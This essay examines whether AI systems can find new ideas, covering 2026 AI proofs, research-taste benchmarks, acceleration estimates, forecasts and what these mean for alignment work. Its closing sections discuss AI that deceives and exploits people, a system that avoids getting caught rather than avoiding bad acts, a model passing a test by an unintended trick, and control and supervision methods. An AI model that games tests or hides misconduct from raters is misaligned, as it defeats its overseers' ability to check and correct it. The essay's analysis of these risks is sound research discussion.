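The results are more encouraging for combinations of skills than for new strategies. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could teach a model to apply one operation on a string of text to the result of another, which they count as a new skill. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, the researchers knew exactly what was in the model's pretraining data, which is impossible with most language models. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with far more attempts.

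Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The solution (3 + 4) × (7 − 5) = 14 multiplies the results of two separate calculations, while in 3 + (4 × (7 − 5)) = 11 each result becomes the right-hand number in the next calculation. The trained models found solutions with structures absent from their training, but they still struggled with the second kind of structure.

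Whether a model can combine skills depends heavily on what its training rewards. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had practiced two mathematical skills separately often scored above 69 percent on each but mostly failed on problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while practice on the separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks. So some failures to combine skills come from the choice of training tasks rather than a limit of neural networks.

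New strategies are much rarer. In *OMEGA*, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings where a problem required a different kind of solution from those in training. Sun and colleagues found a similar weakness in models trained to write programs that simulate a bouncing ball. The models handled smaller boxes and some combinations of rotating boxes and rotating objects, but did badly when special starting conditions required a new approach.

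In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) show how this can happen, using arithmetic on a clock with 11 hours, disguised with unfamiliar symbols. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations, and these are easiest to solve by working forward. For example, starting at 7, adding 3, adding 10 and multiplying by 4 gives 3. Other problems gave the final number and asked for the starting one, and these are easiest to solve by working backward and undoing each operation.

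One model learned from forward solutions, one from backward solutions and one from both, and all three scored about 80 percent. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forward model leveled off at about 60 percent and the backward model at about 50. The model that knew both methods reached at least 95 percent because it learned which method suited each problem. Neither of the other models discovered the method it hadn't been taught.

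That is a clear failure to invent, but the conditions were unfavorable. The model had only 1.5 billion weights, trained for at most 1,000 steps, and was penalized for departing too far from its earlier behavior. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also saw models learn to chain more steps together. They call this improving an old strategy, but Yuan and colleagues would probably call it a new skill. So the disagreement is partly about what counts as new, as it was with Heninger's chess strategies.

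AlphaZero's network started with random weights and learned every strategy through self-play, so reinforcement learning can produce knowledge that no base model contained. But there are vastly more possible texts than legal chess moves, so a language model that explores at random rarely finds anything worth rewarding. Yue and colleagues suggest better exploration and longer interaction with an environment as remedies.

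### The proofs of 2026

A model's abilities are much easier to trace on open problems, since it can't have read a solution that nobody had found. In 2026, AI systems solved several of the most famous open problems, and in some cases mathematicians have said where the main ideas came from.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. Their proof descends from an argument that the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem in 1969. Stepanov bounded the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial with a repeated root at each solution. A polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ roots, counting repetitions. If each of $N$ solutions is a root repeated $m$ times, then

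$$N \le \frac{d}{m}$$

More repetitions give a tighter bound. But mathematicians detect repeated roots by differentiating, and whole numbers have no ordinary derivative, so it was hard to see how the argument could apply to primes.

Alpöge had been trying to combine two very different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and steered Claude towards the corresponding setting for the primes. By Alpöge's account, Claude then made dozens of astonishing suggestions. Alpöge singles out its proposal to use a long chain of theta lifts, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Each lift in the chain imitates a repetition of a root. For primes up to $X$, the chain has length $\sqrt{X}$, so primes up to a million need a thousand lifts. Claude found what may be the most surprising step, though Alpöge supplied the direction and the method descends from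 Stepanov's work.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes checking the proof on computers at the University of Waterloo. The proof consists of 175,187 files and depends only on the three standard axioms of the proof checker Lean. In that sense the whole proof recombines axioms, as most formal mathematics does. Rubinstein's draft guide is more informative about novelty because it includes a census of the published results that the proof uses. The 265-page guide still leaves 13 numbered hypotheses without a proof written for human readers, so mathematicians can't yet say exactly how much of the argument is new.

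Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, thinks that until the Riemann hypothesis was proved, it was reasonable to respond to earlier results by saying that AI might be solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). People had named that problem in advance, more often than any other, as one whose solution would be a sign of dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky says that a week before the proof, forecasters still didn't expect one until 2035.

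The Unique Games Conjecture is a clearer case of a new idea from a model. A unique game is a puzzle in which each rule links two variables, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by picking a value for one variable and following the rules from there. The conjecture is that it is NP-hard even to distinguish games in which almost all the rules can hold at once from games in which hardly any can, meaning that this is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

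Proving this requires translating a problem already known to be NP-hard into a unique game, so that a fast method for the game would also solve the original problem. OpenAI's AI found such a proof in October 2026. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse*. She knows the earlier attempts well and would likely recognize a borrowed construction.

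The same month, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of $n$ variables to satisfy a list of conditions with up to three parts each. It implied that the worst-case solving time must grow at least as fast as $2^{cn}$ for some fixed positive $c$. OpenAI's system found a method whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$. Anthropic published its own refutation and said an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

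Researchers had based many results on the assumption that no such algorithm existed, so much of the relevant literature would have steered a model away from the answer. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Like the grandmasters, these researchers could learn something from a machine's output that they hadn't worked out for themselves.

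*Why Can't AI Tell Jokes?*, an essay based on Ord's account of hyperpolation, put the number of wholly AI-driven scientific discoveries at "precisely zero". That is no longer true. The essay also claims, more carefully, that models do best when they apply existing tricks to new areas. The Riemann proof partly fits this, since it applies Stepanov's method in a new area, but the Unique Games proof, as Moshkovitz describes it, doesn't.

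People posed all three problems, however, and the systems could use a proof checker to test their attempted proofs. The results are therefore weaker evidence about whether the systems can choose problems or judge ideas that no test can check. Benson-Tilsen has said that proving something new is a much lower bar than thinking of a concept that mathematicians find interesting. He would be surprised if mathematicians began building theories with many concepts taken directly from models' reasoning. The new construction for unique games could become such a concept, but it is too early to tell.

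### Whether anyone could test for a transformation

In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that AI agents have two of the three kinds of creativity described by the philosopher Margaret Boden. In their view, agents have combinational creativity, which joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, and exploratory creativity, which finds new ideas within an existing style or set of rules. They lack transformational creativity, which changes the rules so that previously unthinkable ideas become possible. One of the paper's examples is GPT-5.2, which found a new formula in theoretical physics by spotting a pattern in simpler expressions. Franceschelli and Musolesi class this as extrapolation.

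Their main reason is that a language model is a probabilistic model of human language, so even the tools an agent writes for itself stay within what people already do. They allow an exception for models that further training has pushed away from human patterns. That exception is large, because reinforcement learning with checkable rewards doesn't require a correct proof to resemble a human one.

Franceschelli and Musolesi also admit that testing for transformational creativity is an open and perhaps unsolvable problem. Whoever builds such a test must specify the new dimension the system should discover, which is itself a creative act. They expect to recognize the ability only when agents do things like found an unprecedented style of art or derive a new non-Euclidean geometry. By that standard, nobody could say in advance what would refute their claim.

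### Heninger's six predictions

Heninger's predictions in *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas* have the advantage that they specify the invention in advance. The proofs of 2026 don't test them, because each prediction concerns a model that has never encountered the thing it is supposed to invent. A leading language model can make up a language on request, but it was trained on text in hundreds of real languages and many discussions of invented ones. The deadline for the predictions is 2050. Nobody appears to have run any of the six experiments as Heninger describes them, but several projects have come close enough to be informative.

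Three of the predictions concern language, grammar and writing. In 2017 Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel trained simulated agents that had to direct one another around a simple two-dimensional world. The agents started with meaningless symbols, gave them meanings and combined them, for example using one for an action and another for a place. Their language was much simpler than Nicaraguan Sign Language, and the designers had to discourage large vocabularies to get the agents to combine symbols, but the agents had no human language to copy.

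Heninger notes that children who grow up with almost no human contact don't invent a language, so interaction within a group seems to be important. Yet two of the predictions concern image models that have nobody to communicate with. If such a model never developed grammar or writing, it would resemble the isolated child, and its failure would be weak evidence about neural networks in general. A group of networks with something to communicate would be a fairer test. In 2021 Daniela Mihai and Jonathon Hare did something similar with drawing, training one network to sketch a photograph so that another could pick out the photograph from several. Sketches of objects are still a long way from writing, which represents a language.

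The prediction about a language model trained on a single language is easier to test, but Heninger points out that most collections of text in one language contain samples of others. Researchers would have to remove every foreign-language quotation, and probably most discussions of grammar and translation too.

For cubism, the closest attempt is a 2024 project on "art-free" image generation. The researchers filtered paintings and other graphic art out of a set of images, trained a model on the rest, and then showed it a few works in a particular style. The model learned to imitate the style from those few examples, but Heninger's model would have to invent cubism without any.

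Heninger's physics example is the invention of quantum mechanics by an AI that has learned to fit classical theories to data. The example depends heavily on which data the AI gets. Max Planck took the first step in 1900 by combining two formulas that each worked for only part of the spectrum of light from a hot object. He introduced packets of energy afterward, to explain why the combined formula worked. In 2020 AI Feynman, a program that uses neural networks to help find formulas in tables of numbers, recovered a version of Planck's formula. But its table already included Planck's constant as a variable, so a person had supplied the essential new quantity. Even with the formula, a system would still have to explain why it worked, as Planck did, and then develop the rest of quantum mechanics, which took others another 25 years.

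The last prediction is that a theorem prover that knows only Euclidean geometry won't invent hyperbolic geometry. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from 2024, is close to the system needed to test this, since its language model learned from 100 million computer-generated examples of Euclidean geometry. But the model can only suggest additions to a diagram, such as a new point, and a conventional program then draws conclusions using rules that assume Euclid's axioms. AlphaGeometry therefore can't propose a different axiom, however well it learns. Sublime's argument about fixed outputs applies almost perfectly here, so AlphaGeometry's failure to invent hyperbolic geometry can't confirm Heninger's argument about networks. A fair test would use a prover that can write its own axioms and was trained on data that never mentions non-Euclidean geometries.

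### Models that know only the past

Removing a single idea from a model's training is hard, as Benson-Tilsen found with the proposal to withhold angular momentum. Nobody appears to have tried that experiment on a full-sized language model, and it would require paying for a whole pretraining run. Training only on text from before a cut-off date is more practical, because it removes a discovery along with everything people later wrote about it.

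Hassabis's proposed test applies this method to general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, with 1911 as the date. The choice of year greatly affects what the test would measure. Einstein had published the equivalence of acceleration and gravity in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light. Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into one geometry in 1908, and the mathematics of curved spaces was older. A model with the physics and mathematics of 1911 would therefore start with most of the theory's ingredients.

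A model with a 1911 cut-off would also start with the insight about the falling person, which Zahavy considers impossible for language models to reach. If the model passed the test, Zahavy could therefore say that the hardest part had been in its training data. A 1906 cut-off would test that part too.

Some models trained only on old texts already exist. In 2025 a team that included historians at the University of Zurich announced Ranke-4B, a family of models with different cut-off dates, the earliest in 1913. Each has 4 billion weights and was trained on about 80 billion tokens, hundreds of times fewer than the 20 to 30 trillion that LeCun gives for a large language model. In 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on English text from before 1931.

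Talkie gives an early hint of what such models can do with ideas newer than their training data. Its training data contained no computer programs, but when its input included some examples of Python code, it could sometimes write very short programs. In one case, given a function that encoded a message by shifting letters, it produced the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This shows that it could apply a familiar idea, reversing an operation, in an unfamiliar notation, but that is far from inventing a theory.

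Anyone who ran the 1911 test on a much larger model would have to guard against leaks of later knowledge. A scan of an old book may include a modern introduction, and a library may have recorded the wrong date for a later edition. Asking for a new theory of gravity would also reveal that the old one needs replacing, which most physicists in 1911 had little reason to believe. A stricter test would give the model the physics of the time and let it decide what to work on.

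Success under those conditions would be strong evidence against Heninger, but failure would mean much less unless the model could handle the ordinary physics of 1911. Models trained on so little text probably can't.

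## Whether AI could itself find a missing breakthrough

If the sceptics are right that AGI requires a basic idea that current techniques lack, AGI could still be near or far away, because someone might find the idea next year or in fifty years. Optimists expect a short delay because they think AI companies would search hard for the idea if progress stalled, and AI systems would help them.

### How long the next paradigm might take

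In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that the wait for a breakthrough will be short. He relies on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so he expects an equally important idea in about nine more. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so he expects an idea as important as deep learning itself to take about sixteen years.

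A simple formula produces these estimates. If $a$ years have passed since the last such idea, the chance of waiting more than $t$ further years is

$$P(\text{wait} > t) = \frac{a}{a+t}$$

The chance that the new idea has not yet arrived is one half when $t = a$ and three quarters when $t = a/3$. So there is a 25 percent chance that it arrives within three years if it is as big as the transformer, or within about five if it is as big as deep learning. Alexander points out that this is roughly when people who think language models are enough expect AGI.

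But the same formula gives a 25 percent chance of waiting more than 27 years for a breakthrough comparable to the transformer, and more than 48 years for one comparable to deep learning. The formula is therefore a good reason not to count on a long delay, but it gives little support for expecting a short one. Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than the formula implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast and AI systems will soon add to it.

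The answer also depends on how basic the missing idea is. Counting from the multilayer neural network, which Alexander dates to 1967, moves the 25 percent point to about twenty years. He sets that case aside because the brain is a neural network. This is a fair reply to LeCun, who wants to keep neural networks, but it assumes that Heninger is wrong to think brains do something that artificial networks can't. The formula also estimates when the next idea of a given size will arrive, which may not be the idea that AGI needs.

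Alexander also argues that no leading company has much reason to bet on anything else while more compute keeps improving language models. If the improvement stopped, he expects the companies to spend a few confused months trying the alternatives they already have. Most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, but the data centers for the next idea already exist. Genewein and colleagues similarly expect paradigm shifts to come in response to current methods reaching their limits.

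When companies turned to reinforcement learning in 2024, they showed how fast they can adopt an idea they already have. That is encouraging if LeCun's JEPA turns out to be the missing breakthrough, but nobody has a comparable method for what Byrnes calls "real" continual learning.

### A researcher without the missing ability

If nobody has yet had the missing idea, the delay depends much more on whether AI can help find it. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel doubted that it could. Companies were training models in skills one by one, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel, and Patel argued that this would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job by themselves. He also found it very implausible that an automated researcher would work out how to build a humanlike learner without having a child's ability to learn.

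An AI may be able to find a way to build an ability it lacks, just as engineers who can't fly design aircraft. It needs the abilities that the research requires, which may not include the one it is trying to build. The ability LeCun thinks is missing, a sense of how physical objects behave, probably matters little for designing a learning algorithm. Continual learning matters more, because a long project depends on what the researcher learns along the way, although good notes may replace some of it. If the missing ability is forming new concepts, as Benson-Tilsen thinks, and the breakthrough is a new concept, then AI can't make the breakthrough itself.

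So the length of the delay depends on the earlier dispute about whether networks can find new ideas. If they can, even a large gap should close fairly quickly; otherwise, people should expect to have to find the breakthrough, with AI as an assistant.

Even an assistant could shorten the search. Suppose that having the ideas takes a share $s$ of the work, and that AI does everything else $k$ times as fast. Then

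$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{s + (1-s)/k}$$

If coming up with ideas is a fifth of the work and AI does the rest ten times as fast, a search that would have taken 20 years takes less than six, but more than 16 if ideas are four fifths of the work. Nobody knows the share for a breakthrough, and it could well be nearly all of the work, since the people looking may not know which experiments to run.

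### How much AI already speeds up research

The best measurement of AI's effect on AI research so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks on it, from August to October, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and studying internal data on benchmark results, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic could redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

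Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index as its main measure, METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

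*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of it. Taken literally, that means Anthropic is now progressing at 1.9 times its earlier rate with AI and would be progressing at about 1.2 times that rate without it. But METR calls the 80 percent estimate substantially uncertain, and other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

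In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR who did not work on the assessment, considers what happens if the acceleration compounds. A naive extrapolation then gives superintelligence within a year. The time can be this short in a simple model where research speed doubles whenever the field makes as much progress as it used to make in two years. If the latest doubling took a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three months, so all future doublings together take one year.

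That result is very sensitive to diminishing returns. If each doubling needs $g$ times as much progress as the one before, each step takes $g/2$ times as long. The steps get shorter only if $g$ is below 2. If $g$ is above 2, they get longer and there is no explosion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no strong diminishing returns and no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. Genewein and colleagues name two bottlenecks that could appear later. Even very fast digital researchers must wait for ever larger experiments to finish, and they need reliable ways to evaluate their own work.

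For someone who thinks a breakthrough is missing, a more basic problem is that the index measures how quickly Anthropic's models improve on well-specified tasks. Better data, better code and more training tasks can all raise the score without any new principle. If current techniques have a limit, faster research would help companies reach it sooner. By Alexander's argument, they would also start looking for a replacement sooner, but that wouldn't show that AI could find one.

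### Choosing the next experiment

This search would need the judgment usually called research taste, which includes choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from the results. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the last two in *TasteVal*, using eight AI research tasks that they wrote and kept unpublished so that models couldn't train on them. In a sample task that they didn't use, the researcher must select 500 million tokens from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts good text in all nine as well as possible.

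Jaffe and Sherburn separated taste from programming skill by having the tested model only describe experiments and interpret results, while Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran all the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 graphics processor. They also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind to do the same tasks with the same coder. They used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

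The score is a ratio of computing time:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{hours the expert needed to reach a result}}{\text{hours the model needed to reach it}}$$

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because models did far better on some tasks than on others. An average attempt cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has kept doubling about every 15 months. So most of the recent change is in how quickly models reach a good result.

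To look for new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn also had another model search the literature and sort 540 of the final submissions into four classes: tuned versions of a known recipe, combinations of known parts, known parts with a structural change, and inventions with at least one part that was new to the literature. None of the 540 was an invention, and neither was any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts, including failed and rejected ones.

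The human experts produced no inventions either, so this result supports the sceptics less strongly than it first appears to. Of the experts' submissions, 20 percent were tuned, 72 percent combined and 8 percent modified. Apparently, good researchers recombine existing ideas when they have forty hours on one processor and a score to improve. The test therefore shows that models can do the ordinary work of AI research efficiently, but it provides very little evidence about whether people or models would be better at finding a new paradigm.

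The clear score also matters. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data, so each model had to invent its own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never tried this version, so they might have slowed down just as much.

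### Judging ideas without a test

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested an earlier step, deciding which of two research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research. Experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs on which the researchers felt strongly confident. They estimate that another human researcher would agree with the preferred answer 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time.

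Guessing on 92 pairs would give 50 percent on average, and between about 40 and 60 percent nineteen times out of twenty, so Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from chance. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026. Two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, although Astra's developer was by then publishing proofs of famous conjectures.

The correct answer here is only what researchers prefer, and they may be wrong. Even so, scores close to chance look more like a lack of judgment than better judgment. A model could in principle have better judgment than the researchers, but its answers would then probably match theirs on the easy cases.

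*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar split in political science. It compared models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

These results fit together because running an experiment gives feedback to the person or model that chose it. A model in TasteVal that picks a bad experiment gets a bad score within hours and tries something else, so it can succeed with mediocre first guesses. Developers can also train models on these scores because they are checkable rewards. A model that picks the worse of two proposals gets no such feedback, and researchers may not know for years which was better. This is the verifier gap that Cao and Yang describe, and choosing between proposals is where it would most slow a search for new paradigms.

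How much it matters depends on whether the missing breakthrough would show its value in a small experiment, as the transformer did. The largest model in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer beat the best existing translation systems, and training it took about $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ arithmetic operations, which a single H100 can do in less than a day. A model with TasteVal's budget could have tested the transformer with time to spare, if it had generated the idea. But deep neural networks often did no better than rival methods for decades, and they clearly outperformed them only when researchers had far more data and faster processors. A system that chose which ideas to pursue by their test scores would probably have dropped deep neural networks before then.

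AI research has an advantage over most sciences here, because people have already built tests for several abilities that sceptics consider missing, including EBR-bench for learning from practice and ARC-AGI-3 for unfamiliar games. An AI looking for a better way to learn would know roughly what success looked like, and a new learning algorithm is a precise object that a computer can run. In that respect it resembles the new construction in the Unique Games proof more than Einstein's theory of gravity. But the search could find a trick that passes the test without the ability being tested, as GPT-6 Astra did with the overpowered card.

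### What forecasters expect

Some models of AI progress depend on how research taste will improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into one by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the probability of it arriving before 2030 rose from 46 to 69 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the parts of taste they didn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve as fast as those they did. The results from TASTE give good reason to doubt that assumption.

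They also tried a model by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues that describes the conditions under which AI could keep improving its own algorithms without help. If AI directs all of the research, the new trend is fast enough for this under most of the model's assumptions. If a third of the research budget still goes to people, the improvement sustains itself only under the more favorable assumptions, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 percent of spending. So a lasting need for human ideas could slow the rest of the research.

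Individual forecasters disagree about dates and about whether anything basic is missing. On November 25, 2026, Shane Legg gave a provisional 65 percent chance of minimal AGI, his term for matching what people can typically do, before 2028. He sees no fundamental blocker, so his forecast relies on extending current methods. In October, Demis Hassabis, whose standard for AGI is much higher, expected it within two to three years. Yet in late 2025 he suspected that it would need one or two more breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer. If he still thinks so, he expects those breakthroughs very soon, a possibility that Alexander says people overlook.

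Patel has changed his view the most. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. If automated researchers come first, as he expects, they could supply whatever is still missing, which he had found implausible a year before. But the proofs of 2026 are weaker evidence that AI can choose what to work on.

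Ege Erdil, who helped to correct the Chinchilla constants, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on November 27, Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation and put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent. He has long argued that compute for experiments limits AI research as much as ideas do. On this view, even an AI with excellent ideas would have to wait for the hardware to test them, and a million automated researchers sharing the same data centers would slow one another down. Erdil expects further innovations to be necessary but thinks they tend to follow growth in compute.

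Surveys of AI researchers are a poor guide to who is right. Sarma and colleagues report that between two surveys a year apart, the median date researchers gave for machines outperforming people at every task became 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labor became 48 years earlier. Wording the same milestone differently shifts the answers by 10 to 15 years, at least as much as the gap between Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040.

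## What the answer changes for alignment research

Alignment researchers have to start work before anyone knows what kind of system AGI will be. If current techniques are enough, they can already experiment on early versions of the systems that worry them. If a breakthrough has to come first, much of what they learn may apply only to models that nobody will be building by then. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) guesses that more than 95 percent of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He says many of them accept that the algorithms could change, but answer every other question about the future as though they won't.

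### The case for starting with current techniques

When Christiano argued for studying prosaic AGI in 2016, he worried that reinforcement learning maximizes a reward that a program can easily calculate, and nobody can calculate human wishes that way. He imagined an automated company that learns to maximize its profit. It might sell better products, but it might also manipulate governments and extort its rivals, and it could eventually become more powerful than its owners or the police.

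Christiano thought that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research even though it might never arrive. Part of his reasoning was that an early AGI is more likely to use existing methods, and he guessed that an hour of alignment work is worth about ten times as much if AGI arrives within 15 years as if it arrives later. If, for example, there is a 10 percent chance of prosaic AGI within 15 years and a 90 percent chance of another kind later, an hour spent on prosaic AGI is worth slightly more (0.1 × 10 = 1) than an hour spent on the other kind (0.9 × 1 = 0.9).

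Researchers also lose little by starting before they know how AGI will be designed. Even if every possible design needed its own approach to alignment, they could work on the most likely one. If that design has a probability of 25 percent, knowing the right design in advance would make their work at most four times as productive. But this assumes that the right design is among those they are considering, which it won't be if AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet.

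Christiano answered that whatever people do build will probably share many techniques with today's systems. He also thought that if nobody could align prosaic AGI, people would learn early that they had to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe.

### Why the results might not transfer

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes doubts that the shared techniques are the ones that matter for alignment. He expects AGI to come from a kind of reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet, which he calls brain-like AGI. One part would learn to predict what happens next, another to estimate how much reward a plan will bring, and the system would carry out the plan with the highest estimate. The most similar existing system is MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and video games without being given the rules.

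Pretraining turns a language model's observations directly into behavior, so where people usually write a certain word, the model learns to write it too. By contrast, a person who sees a man queue and then get ice cream learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but joins the queue only if they want some. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to learn about people in this second way. It could understand kindness as a fact about human behavior, but its goals would come from its reward function. Unless that function made it care about people, he expects it to deceive and exploit them whenever that served its goals, and he says nobody knows how to write such a function.

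He worries much less about today's language models, because he thinks they mostly do what a person would do. In his made-up example of a difficult proof, the chance of a correct answer is $10^{-50}$ with random weights, 0.1 percent after pretraining, 1 percent after training on feedback, and 30 percent after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Pretraining therefore accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten of improvement, or 95 percent.

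Reinforcement learning sometimes improves a model far more than those figures suggest, as it did with Sun and colleagues' puzzle-solving model, and it now takes up a much larger share of training. Byrnes says people should worry more as models get a larger share of their ability from reinforcement learning, so by his reasoning current models are becoming less reassuring.

Byrnes's objection therefore matters even if current techniques lead to AGI. In the discussion under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. For science to accumulate there as it did among people, something would have to decide which new ideas to keep, and he argues that it would have to judge them by their results. After enough centuries, little in the models would still come from human text.

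A commenter suggested that a system built from human imitation might keep humanlike goals while it got better at pursuing them. People also judge ideas by results, and most people aren't ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to evolved social instincts. There is a little evidence on whether habits learned from text would last as well. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. That counts somewhat against the idea that models become steadily more ruthless, but the comparison covers only two models and a very short period compared with the thousands of years Byrnes considers.

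Byrnes also disagrees with most of the field about when the work has to happen. He expects superintelligence to arrive at most about two years after a time when the new design still seems irrelevant to AGI, and he thinks one consumer graphics card might be enough to train a human-level system. If so, researchers would have to solve most of the problem before the design attracted attention, and governments couldn't do much by watching large data centers. These are guesses about an algorithm that doesn't exist, but they explain why he studies the brain's social instincts instead of language models.

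### What would carry over

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Byrnes that interpretability, training on human feedback and control (ways of using a model safely without trusting it) should transfer easily to new designs. He expects any new design to use language models as components, so the change would be gradual. But these three methods differ a lot in how much they depend on human text.

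Evaluations depend least on the answer. A test that gives an agent an opportunity to cheat and records what it does works the same way whatever is inside the agent. But the result describes the system on the day of the test, and a system with continual learning may work out a week later how to do something it failed at. Even for a model with fixed weights, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

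Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, should carry over fairly well to any design that uses neural networks. It worked on AlphaZero, which learned without any human text, though Lomasov and colleagues had more trouble with another chess network. Language models are easier to interpret partly because their last layer relates internal vectors to words.

Of the alignment methods, training on values probably depends most on human text. Byrnes compares training on human feedback to "a gentle thumb on the scale", because it favors some of the model's existing humanlike habits over others. Brain-like AGI would have no such habits, so the feedback would have to build its whole character. Raters can reward only what they notice, so a system that avoided doing bad things would earn the same reward as one that avoided getting caught. Written principles would have a similar weakness.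 A language model trained on descriptions of an honest assistant can come to act like one, but a brain-like system might learn only that its developers want it to be honest.

Byrnes is also pessimistic about using weaker AIs to supervise stronger ones. He argues that if an AI has spent six months planning a company, a supervisor that hasn't learned what the AI learned can't check even one decision in a thousand without redoing most of the project. This claim seems too strong. Auditors find fraud in companies they couldn't have run themselves, because a false invoice is much easier to recognize than a bad strategy.

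Continual learning and heavier use of reinforcement learning would both weaken existing alignment methods, and both could come from extending current techniques. So to judge whether their results will last, researchers should ask where a system's behavior comes from rather than whether the system counts as a breakthrough.

### Whether fixed outputs make a system safe

Sublime concludes, more reassuringly, that because neural networks have fixed outputs, it is "absolutely impossible" for one to connect to systems it wasn't supposed to reach. In Sublime's view, the real dangers are misuse and unreliability, including fake videos, lost jobs and errors for which nobody is clearly responsible. Those worries are reasonable whether or not the argument about outputs is right, but it would be a mistake to rely on that argument to contain an AI agent.

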